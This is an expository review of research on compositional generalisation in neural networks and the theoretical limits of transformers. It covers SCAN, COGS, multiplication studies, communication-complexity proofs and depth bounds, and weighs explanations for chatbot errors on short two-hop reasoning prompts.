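Studies of compositional generalisation and tests with short prompts both show that a model can do every single step correctly and still get the combination wrong. Researchers who study compositional generalisation choose what a network learns and hold back some combinations for the test. Outsiders don't know which combinations a commercial chatbot was trained on, and "west of" followed by "south of" is unlikely to be new to any chatbot. The studies of compositional generalisation therefore don't show that chatbots fail on two-hop prompts because the combinations are new to them.

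### Training on some combinations, testing on others

The standard experiment on compositional generalisation uses an artificial language small enough for researchers to control every example. They train a network on some combinations of words and test it on others. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of this research, explains that such tests are hard because the training and test examples differ systematically. Neural networks do well when both sets come from the same source, but here they have to go beyond the training examples rather than fill gaps between them.

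Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It is a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with the correct list of actions. For example, the correct output for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The table shows the best accuracy any network reached on the commands missing from its training data.

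| Commands missing from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

A network trained on a random 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right, so new combinations were not a problem in themselves. The failures came from systematic gaps in the training data. In the "turn left" test, the network still saw the left-turn action inside other commands, such as "walk left", but in the "jump" test it saw the jump action only as the response to a one-word command.

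Lake and Baroni concede that this may be too little information, because nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Accuracy rose to 38% when they added eight longer "jump" commands and to 88% when they added 32, whereas a person who knows what "walk twice" means would presumably need none.

The networks failed on long commands partly because they stopped too early. When the researchers forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed for. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of turning actions into commands.

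Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced *COGS*, which is closer to ordinary English, and trained small networks, including transformers, to translate its sentences into logical formulas. The training data contained "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never used "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, as in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". Across 21 such gaps, the networks' average accuracy was between 16% and 35%, compared with 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy was lower on new combinations of grammatical structures than on familiar words in new positions. One structural test used phrases nested three to 12 deep, after training on phrases nested no more than two deep.

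In some of those errors, the network may have understood the sentence but written its formula in the wrong form. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores.

*Compositionality decomposed* tests compositional generalisation in five ways, using instructions for editing strings of letters, such as "append swap F G H , repeat I J". "Swap" exchanges the first and last letters, giving H G F, and "repeat" gives I J I J. "Append" joins the results into H G F I J I J. The table shows how a transformer did.

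| Test | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Does it get new examples right? | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Can it combine functions it never saw side by side? | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Can it handle longer inputs than in training? | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity | Does it treat synonyms alike? | 0.98 |
| Localism | Does it give the same output when forced to work out the parts first? | 0.54 |
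| Overgeneralisation | Does it apply a rule to exceptions during training? | 0.88 |

The substitutivity score fell to 0.90 when one of the synonyms had appeared only in very short inputs. The localism score bears most directly on composition. If the transformer normally worked out the inner parts and then combined them, forcing it to do so should not have changed its output, but the output changed almost half the time. Every network got the maximum score on inputs with only one function, so the transformer could handle single steps.

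### Multiplication, puzzles and lists of numbers

These networks were small and learned nothing except the test language. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, the study that Peng and colleagues cite for fuller evidence, took the question to large language models. They used three tasks:

- multiplying numbers of up to five digits;
- solving logic grid puzzles, where clues such as "Eric is the person who owns a Toyota Camry" determine who lives in which house;
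- choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum, without choosing two neighbours.

For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds it by working backwards and storing the best sum available from each position onwards: 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Each new sum depends on the two before it, so the method doesn't have to try every possible choice.

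Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a computation graph, with a node for every value and arrows from the values that produced it. To multiply 7 by 49, we calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write down 3 and carry 6. We then add the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which we write in front of the 3 to get 343. The depth of the graph is the longest path from the question to the answer, and its width indicates how many values the solver must track at once. Multiplication has a much wider graph than a chain of directions, where each step needs only the running result and one more fact.

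GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones, according to *Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023), a summary published by the research institute Ai2. Worked examples with every step written out raised the score on the smaller problems to 92%, but accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

The drop in accuracy from 59% to 4% is steeper than the p^k yardstick predicts. The school method takes nine one-digit multiplications for the smaller problems and 16 for the larger ones. If independent errors in those multiplications caused all the wrong answers, 59% accuracy on the smaller problems would imply about 39% on the larger ones.

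To rule out lack of practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, 142,000 list questions and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. For example, after training on lists of up to five numbers, it did badly on lists of six to ten. Including the written steps in the training data did not solve this, nor did continuing the multiplication training long after the model had stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000.

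GPT-3's failures might have come from the way it splits numbers into tokens, so the researchers also trained GPT-2 XL, an older model, from scratch with one token per digit. Its 90 million training examples included multiplication problems of up to four digits by four digits, yet it still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems. This result complicates the argument about generalisation, because the model failed on a problem size that was in its training data. Multiplication may be hard for such a model to learn even when the test problems are no larger than the training problems.

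### Did the models match familiar pieces?

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models recognised familiar parts of a calculation instead of learning a general method. Part of their evidence is that the models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (73 × 48 must end in 4 because 3 × 8 = 24), and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models would make these errors if they had learned the easy patterns without doing the full calculation.

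For more direct evidence, the researchers took each value in a model's written working and counted how often the complete calculation behind it had appeared in the training data. In both multiplication and the list task, these calculations had appeared much more often for correct answers than for wrong ones.

However, the method may exaggerate the difference. The researchers searched the training examples for the calculations the model wrote, including its mistakes. Those examples contain only correct working, so a step such as 7 × 9 = 73 cannot have a match, and neither can anything built on it. If a match requires the same values, as the definition implies, wrong answers would have fewer matches even if the model had learned a general method and made a mistake in applying it. Counting matches for the correct working of every question would avoid this problem.

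The researchers also sorted the values in the working into four categories, one for correct values and three for errors. The examples in the table come from 7 × 49.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The value and everything behind it are right | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong | 7 × 9 = 73 |
| Propagation error | The calculation is right but an input is wrong | Carrying 7 from that 73, then 28 + 7 = 35 |
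| Restoration error | The value is right but the calculation is wrong | Carrying 7, then 28 + 7 = 34 |

Almost all values near the start of the graph were fully correct, but the proportion fell towards zero with depth. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out single steps but "fail to plan and compose" them.

A propagation error is a step done correctly with a wrong number, and one early mistake can cause many of them. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes and never checks its work would produce this pattern, even without a special weakness in composition.

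Restoration errors are better evidence that the model was doing something other than calculating step by step. They were common in the puzzles and the list task. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error, so the model had evidently not derived those answers from its written steps. The researchers suggest that it had memorised some products from its pretraining data.

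Dziri and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, accuracy falls exponentially as chains get longer. If each step fails with probability ε, and a wrong intermediate result leads back to a right one with probability at most c, accuracy on long chains falls towards c/(c + ε) or lower. With a 2% error rate and a 1% chance of recovery, that limit is a third. This is essentially the p^k yardstick adjusted for lucky recoveries. They note that the result applies to any accurate but imperfect solver, so it does not show a weakness specific to transformers. It also predicts very little loss over two or three steps.

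A dispute in 2025 showed how tests with long solutions can go wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The models solved none of the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that those puzzles have no solution, because the boat held only three people. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A puzzle that takes 2^N − 1 moves needs 32,767 when N is 15, which is more than 300,000 tokens at the Comment's estimate of ten per move. Neither objection applies to puzzles with short solutions. Still, the dispute has little bearing on two-sentence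 prompts, because River Crossing is mainly a test of search. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), five pairs and a boat can be arranged in 2,048 ways before unsafe arrangements are ruled out.

### How much data does a composition need?

Transformers can learn to compose, but they may need a great deal of training. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter LLaMA model from scratch on several simple tasks and on a task that combined them.

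In one combined task, the last two characters of a word point to the next word, so "ab4fq" points to whichever word starts with "fq". The model has to follow these pointers through a jumbled list and write down the word to the right of each word it reaches. The simpler tasks are copying a list forwards, copying it backwards, following the pointers, and following them while writing down both the word reached and the word to its right. Together they cover every operation in the combined task.

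The model needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks put together. A model that reused what it had learned should need relatively few. Three other combined tasks, including multiplication, also needed more examples than their parts. Training on the parts alongside the combination gave little or no advantage over training on the combination alone, which suggests that the model learned the combination from scratch.

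A smaller model learned the pointer task from 300,000 examples when the researchers also trained its middle layers to identify the intermediate words. The larger model, without that extra training, scored zero after the same number of examples. A simple search program learned the task from one example, but it started with the basic operations built in, so it had much less to learn.

Thomm and colleagues also prove that networks that memorise their examples need far more data than an ideal learner on certain classes of problems. They do not prove that problems about directions or family relations belong to these classes.

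It's unclear how far these results apply to chatbots, which were trained on far more varied text. In prompting tests, GPT-4 never solved the pointer task without writing code, even after seeing worked examples. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 70% when given a description of the method and room to reason. The lists contained deliberate false trails, so some of GPT-4's failures may come from following the wrong pointer, much as models lost track of the next fact in shuffled stories about directions.

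### When do transformers generalise?

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had introduced SCAN, reported a success in 2023 with a small transformer and a method called meta-learning for compositionality. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the method. Lake and Baroni's network learned from 100,000 tiny languages, each with different meanings for its words. In one language, "dax" might mean a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle. "Zup fep" must then mean three red circles.

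The meaning of "dax" changed from one language to the next, so memorising it was useless. The network had to work out the meanings of words from the examples it was given and recombine those meanings. After this training, it interpreted new instructions about as systematically as people did.

Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In one problem, L-shaped objects move down a cell, green objects flip over, and objects near a grey diagonal grow. A model is given examples of each rule alone and each pair of rules, and must then apply all three at once. For comparison, the researchers gave models three examples of the full combination. The table shows how often each model produced exactly the right grid.

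| Model | Saw the full combination | Saw only single rules and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64% | 1% |
| Small meta-trained transformer | 99.9% | 78% |

The small transformer had only 5.7 million parameters, but it was trained on about 83,000 problems in this format, so the comparison doesn't show that it reasons better than the chatbots in general. GPT-4o and Gemini did badly even when shown the full combination, so much of their difficulty probably lay in handling the grids. o3-mini's fall from 64% to 1% is stronger evidence that it had trouble combining rules. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules.

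The result does show that a transformer can generalise to combinations of transformations it was not trained on. Further training on the examples supplied with the test problems also helped a much larger transformer. This eight-billion-parameter model, already specialised in grid puzzles, improved from 0.7% to 78.2%.

The small transformer averaged 87% across four versions of the data. It scored 75% without examples of single rules, but only 21% without examples of pairs. It was far more reliable at adding a third rule to pairs it had seen than at building the whole combination from single rules.

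Other work finds that broad coverage of the possible combinations is important for compositional generalisation. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks by combining modules, each a small set of network weights. They mostly trained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of a transformer. Larger networks and more training tasks both improved results on new combinations. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible combinations, and transformers needed fewer tasks than multilayer perceptrons.

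This worked only if the training data contained every module and did not keep one group of modules apart from the rest. Performance also dropped if some modules were rare. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, similarly found that a greater variety of combinations helped image models, while just adding more data did not.

Earlier work on model size alone gave less encouraging results. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that their results on new combinations generally stayed flat or got worse as they fine-tuned larger models. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models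 still beat them.

The 2026 experiments with remembered facts also suggest that training coverage matters, since small transformers could use a fact as the second hop only after suitable practice.

### Are the short-prompt failures the same kind of failure?

Peng and colleagues warn that composition and compositionality are different notions, and the distinction applies here. SCAN and COGS test whether a network can interpret new expressions, while a prompt about Ken and Xaive uses ordinary sentences and tests whether a model can infer what follows from them. A model could understand both sentences perfectly and still fail to combine the two directions.

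The closest links between the two areas are studies that trained models on short chains of relations and tested them on longer ones. The early networks trained on CLUTRR's family stories did worse as the stories got longer. Models trained on the STaR problems about regions and intervals learned a shortcut that relied on "equals" and worked only on some problems. These results show that failures of compositional generalisation occur with family, spatial and temporal relations, but not that the same failures explain how chatbots without such training handle two facts.

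The training data is known for SCAN, COGS and the models that Thomm and colleagues trained. In the multiplication study, the researchers knew what training data they had added for GPT-3, but not what the model had learned before. Outsiders know almost nothing about the training data of the January 2024 chatbots. Researchers could make a better comparison with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, by counting how often the text combines each pair of relations and checking whether the model does worse on the rare pairs.

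SCAN tests models on new combinations of words, such as "jump twice", whereas usually only the names are new in a short inference prompt. Eight compass directions make only 64 ordered pairs, and a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen all of them. Novelty is therefore a weak explanation for errors on plainly worded prompts. That explanation is more plausible when researchers invent the relation words, as in DecompSR, but GPT-4o had mostly failed to learn the words themselves.

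Many tests of compositional generalisation use problems deeper or longer than those in training. A two-hop chain, which combines two facts, is about as shallow as composition can be, and the large models in the multiplication study solved the simplest problems almost perfectly. That study therefore gives no reason to expect failure on two-hop chains. Long chains are more comparable because accuracy falls with length in both areas, but this is only weak evidence of a shared cause, since accuracy would fall for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

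The best-established similarity is that models can fail to combine steps they can do individually. The string-editing transformer handled every function on its own, and LLaMA learned every part of the pointer task. Llama 3 8B missed many two-hop questions after answering both parts correctly. There is no such evidence for the six prompts of 2024, because Peng and colleagues reported no one-hop questions.

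When a model must recall facts from training, the cause of failure may be similar too. A recurrent network trained on "jump" only in isolation could not use it in longer commands, and a small transformer trained on a fact only in isolation could not use it as a second hop. In both cases, training on combined examples helped. Experiments on small models support this explanation, but for commercial chatbots it remains a suggestion. It fits less well when the prompt states the facts, since many errors there came from misreading the story, searching for the next fact or missing an unstated convention.

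Wording matters in both areas. The details of the formulas in COGS affect what a network learns, while the wording of a prompt affects how a trained model responds. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example of the second effect. In a well-known type of puzzle, four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The researchers raised the limit to 300 kg, so that one crossing was enough. Claude 3.5 correctly calculated the load as 290 kg and noted that it was within the limit, but still planned five crossings.

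The answer looks like a solution to the familiar puzzle, which would fit Dziri and colleagues' idea that models match patterns they have seen, though a single reply isn't enough to establish that. The model had already done the addition correctly and only had to conclude that everyone could cross together.

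## Does the transformer architecture explain the failures?

The transformer architecture does not explain errors on prompts with only two or three facts. The proven limits on what transformers can compute apply to models with a single layer, to prompts with thousands of facts, or to chains that grow with the prompt. Misreading and a tendency to give likely-sounding answers fit the errors on short prompts better, although nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other on such prompts.

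### Why one layer cannot compose long lists

Peng and colleagues prove their main result, Theorem 1, for a prompt that lists two functions. The first part names everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), the second gives everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question asks for the profession of John's mother. Each function covers n items. The theorem concerns one attention layer with H heads, which are attention units that work side by side. Each head outputs d numbers of p bits each. With logarithms to base 2, the layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

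H(d + 1)p < n log n.

The proof models the layer as a game for three people. Faye knows f, the list of professions, and Grace knows g, the list of mothers. Xavier has to work out f(g(x)), where x is John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other.

Grace's job is easy, because she can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n professions, there are n^n possible lists, so identifying hers takes n log n bits. With four people and four professions, for example, there are 4^4 = 256 possible lists, which takes 8 bits.

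If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages for 256 lists, so at least two lists must share a message. Those two lists give different professions for at least one person. If that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which profession is right.

An attention head has the same problem. Its output is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Faye's facts contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. At p bits per number, all H heads together carry only H(d + 1)p bits from her list.

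### At what size does the limit begin?

A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, roughly the size of one layer in the largest GPT-3 model, can carry 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. If Faye's list needs R more bits than that, then by the theorem the error rate, averaged over random functions, is at least R/(3n log n).

| Items (n) | Bits needed for f | Guaranteed error rate |
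|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | none |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | none |
| 14,350 | 198,156 | just above zero |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 29% |

The guarantee starts at about 14,350 items, or about 28,700 facts in the prompt, and it can never exceed one third. The January 2024 prompts name only three or four people. Faye could describe a function on four people with half of a 16-bit number, so the theorem provides no guarantee for those prompts.

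Peng and colleagues write that the limit applies once the domain is larger than the dimensions of the layer, which are typically in the hundreds. That is about right for a layer with one head, where the threshold is 258 items, but each extra head raises the threshold. They also argue that real layers may fail well below it, because the proof lets the players encode their messages in the best possible way, whereas a real head can only send sums. This is a fair point about single layers, but commercial models have many layers.

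### Is composition the hard part?

The theorem is less about composition than it seems, because the proof shows that looking up f is hard. Peng and colleagues remark that g plays almost no role in the proof, which doesn't count the length of Grace's message. By the same argument, a single layer can fail on a one-hop question, such as a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer has to appear at the last token.

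Attention is good at looking things up, but the difficulty depends on where the name appears in the prompt. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, study a task in which a model receives a list of n bits and a number i, and must return the i-th bit. One small layer is enough if i is in the last token, where the answer has to appear. If i comes first, the model needs two layers. In the Einstein prompt, the last token is a question mark, so an earlier layer must copy the name to that position before a later layer can use it to look up Einstein's birthplace.

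A second layer solves the composition problem in the same way. The first layer finds Helen and the second looks up Helen's profession. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) confirms that two ordinary layers can compose two functions. It also proves that one small layer cannot, even if it stores numbers with unlimited precision.

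According to *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025), one layer can fetch a value directly when the value shares a position with its key. Ordinary text probably takes a few more layers. In "Helen is a doctor", for example, the name and the profession are in different positions, so the model first has to bring them together. But modern models have scores of layers, according to Quanta Magazine.

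Relations that are not functions, such as friendship, could be harder, because a model may have to check many of Ann's friends to find out whether any of them knows Cal. The 2025 paper found no apparent way to do this in general with a fixed number of layers, and it conjectures that small transformers cannot. A prompt with two facts has only one possible link to check, so even a proof of the conjecture would not explain the failures on short chains.

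### What do the other two theorems say?

Theorem 2 concerns a single layer that writes out a chain of thought to apply a function repeatedly, like following a trail of clues where each one gives the location of the next. The layer must write at least a constant times √(n/(Hdp)) steps. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, because it builds on known results about a game in which two players each hold half of the clues.

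With the constant from the proof and the layer described above, the theorem does not require even one written step until n reaches about two billion. It is also a weak objection to chain of thought, since a solver would naturally write one intermediate result per hop. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes this method, in which the number of lookups depends on the number of hops and not on the length of the list.

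Theorem 3 applies to any fixed number of layers but depends on conjectures. Peng and colleagues first show that a program can compute a transformer's output on N tokens using memory that grows only with log N. The program saves memory by recalculating earlier layers whenever it needs them. The class L contains the problems that a program can solve with this much memory.

Derivability, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of allowed steps leads from a starting point to a goal, probably lies outside L. A transformer can solve it reliably at every size only if L equals NL, the class of problems solvable with the same memory by a machine that can also make lucky guesses. Most experts believe the two classes differ. For some other problems, such as evaluating a circuit of logic gates, the theorem requires only the weaker assumption that L differs from P, the class of problems solvable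 in polynomial time.

Such statements describe what happens as problems grow without limit. There are only finitely many prompts of up to 100 tokens, so a large enough network could in principle store the answer to every one. Peng and colleagues say that the difficulty starts only when the depth of a task exceeds log N, which would be about six steps for a prompt of 64 tokens. Two hops are well below that, though six is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the size at which failures begin.

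### How many layers does a chain need?

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, were the first to prove a limit on models with several layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. A model with L layers cannot compose a sequence of L functions if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. A small model with one more layer can, and so can a single-layer model that uses a chain of thought.

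The task is designed so that the model can't combine the functions in advance as it reads. The function it needs last comes first in the prompt, and most steps also depend on information in the question at the end.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt must be before this limit applies. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the length is about 10^(10^34) tokens. Even for two layers of the GPT-3 size, it is about 10^1355 tokens.

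Other proofs show how much a model can do with few layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use a string of letters in which each letter points to whatever followed its previous occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" points to "b", because "b" followed the previous "a". By the same rule, that "b" points to "c", which is the two-hop answer.

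A model needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers to follow k hops, because each layer can double the number of hops covered. Once every position has found its target, the next layer can read the target's target, which covers two hops, and the layer after that can cover four. Following two hops takes three layers, and following 100 takes eight.

Trained models behaved as this formula predicts. Four-layer models learned chains of up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight and six-layer models up to 16. Sanford and colleagues also show that long chains require a depth that grows with log k, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing is true.

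Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, reach similar conclusions about whether a route connects two points in a network, a question much like derivability. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. Although this shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a model will learn them in training, a family of four is far below either limit.

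The limits also do not automatically apply to every task that looks like composition. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), which proves limits for state-space models, points out that rewriting another task as function composition may require exponentially larger tables. To apply such a theorem to compass directions or family trees, one would first have to show that the rewriting keeps the problem about the same size.

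### Do limits on depth affect real models?

Depth affects how well trained models perform on tasks that require many dependent steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine sequences of eight to 128 rearrangements. In the hardest version, each item was one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and the model had to give the overall result. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length. Without written steps, models did well only up to a certain length, which was greater for deeper models.

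Standard benchmarks show a similar pattern. Three models got between 14% and 40% of school arithmetic problems right when Kurtulush made them answer directly, and between 74% and 94% when they used a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell as the number of steps in the problem rose. On multiple-choice science questions, a chain of thought made almost no difference.

Limited depth is one possible reason for this fall in accuracy, but problems with more steps also contain more arithmetic and more chances for error. Under the p^k yardstick, accuracy would fall even for a model with unlimited depth.

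Depth may matter more when a model has to recall facts from training, because the bridge entity can appear too late for the remaining layers to use it. That problem does not apply directly to prompts that state all the facts.

### How much do written steps add?

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and simple gates, where the number of gates grows moderately with the input. TC⁰ is probably much smaller than L, but it includes multiplying two numbers. So neither this limit nor Theorem 3 explains the low scores on long multiplication in *Faith and Fate*.

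Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks which way a person is facing.
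- If it grows as a polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

The claim that a proportional number of steps makes transformers more powerful depends on a conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves without such a conjecture that more steps let transformers solve more problems. Raising the number of steps from r to r^1.01 makes some new problem solvable, provided r is at least the length of the prompt. The proof method does not work for smaller r.

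A line or two of reasoning is already as long as a two-sentence prompt. In 2024, Peng and colleagues let the chatbots reason step by step, so limits on models that answer immediately are a particularly poor explanation for their errors.

### Would a different kind of attention help?

Ordinary attention compares tokens two at a time, while Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares three. It can match the question about John's mother with "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor" together, so a single layer can compose the two functions. In experiments, Strassen attention did much better than ordinary attention on this task and three similar ones.

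The drawback of Strassen attention is that its computation time grows faster with prompt length. Doubling the length of the prompt makes ordinary attention take about four times as long, while a direct calculation of Strassen attention takes eight times as long. A faster algorithm reduces this to just over five times in theory.

*Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows that one layer of Strassen attention still cannot compose three functions. The paper's alternative, tree-attention, drops some of the comparisons. One layer of tree-attention can compose any fixed number of functions, and its running time grows no faster than that of ordinary attention.

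Both designs remove a limit that applies to single layers. They might make models smaller or easier to train, but a chatbot with dozens of layers already has enough depth to combine two stated facts. There is no evidence yet that either design would prevent the errors on short prompts.

### What else could explain errors on short prompts?

Recent results also count against the architecture as the cause. Gemma 4 31B answered 98% of Pashby's short family problems correctly without writing any steps. Qwen2.5-7B scored no better than chance on questions about a person who turns several times, although the architecture can easily handle them. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so a model only has to count the turns of each kind and add them up.

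Training frequency, a rival explanation, is unlikely to account for errors on prompts about "north" and "west", which are common words in common combinations. A model may still do worse with combinations or wordings that it has rarely seen.

Another possible explanation is the training objective. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that because models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, they will favour likely text even when a task has only one right answer. They predict that accuracy depends more on the probability of the correct answer than on the probability of the question. In their tests, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

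Training a model to reason does not remove this effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) compares o1 with five other models on four tasks, including simple ciphers and Pig Latin. All six models were more accurate when the correct output was likely text.

This could explain why seven of the nine replies to the yes-or-no questions in 2024 were "yes", and why the models rarely answered that they lacked information. But nobody measured the probability the models assigned to each answer, so the explanation is a guess after the fact. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 answered "north-east" instead of "north-west", unless "north-east" is the more likely phrase.

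Peng and colleagues suggest a related cause. If a prompt is ambiguous or leaves something out, the most likely next tokens may have similar probabilities. The model can then pick a wrong one by chance, and the rest of the reply builds on it. Errors of this kind should vary between attempts, whereas a high probability for one wrong answer should produce the same mistake each time. The appendix with the six prompts doesn't report repeated attempts.

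The third explanation, misreading, has the most support from larger tests. GPT-5.4 still got many of the longer family stories wrong when a program combined the facts for it. Misreading could also explain the reversed directions in some of the 2024 answers, although the model could have reversed them while combining the facts.

### Which tests would tell these explanations apart?

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
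|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Give longer and longer chains to models of different depths, with no written steps | Accuracy drops at a length that increases with depth |
| Rare combinations in training | Count each pair of relations in a public training text | More errors on rare pairs, even when the answers are equally common |
| Pull towards likely text | Ask the question without the facts to find the model's favourite answer, then make each answer correct equally often | Wrong answers lean towards the favourite |
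| Misreading | Ask about each fact separately | The model gets a fact wrong in a way that would produce its final answer |

Training frequency and likely text are the hardest two explanations to separate, because rare combinations often have rare answers. Questions about directions can help separate them. If Ann is due north of Ben and Ben is due west of Cal, Ann is north-west of Cal. Swapping "north" and "west" in the two facts gives the same answer. A tester can therefore change the combination while keeping the answer fixed, or change the answer by replacing "west" with "east".

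A single error may also have more than one cause. If renaming Bob as Barbara corrected both the answer about Cindy's mother and the answer about Aya's grandchild, the model had probably misread "Bob is the mother of Cindy" because the sentence is so unlikely. If it corrected only the second answer, the model had read the fact correctly and the name had interfered later.
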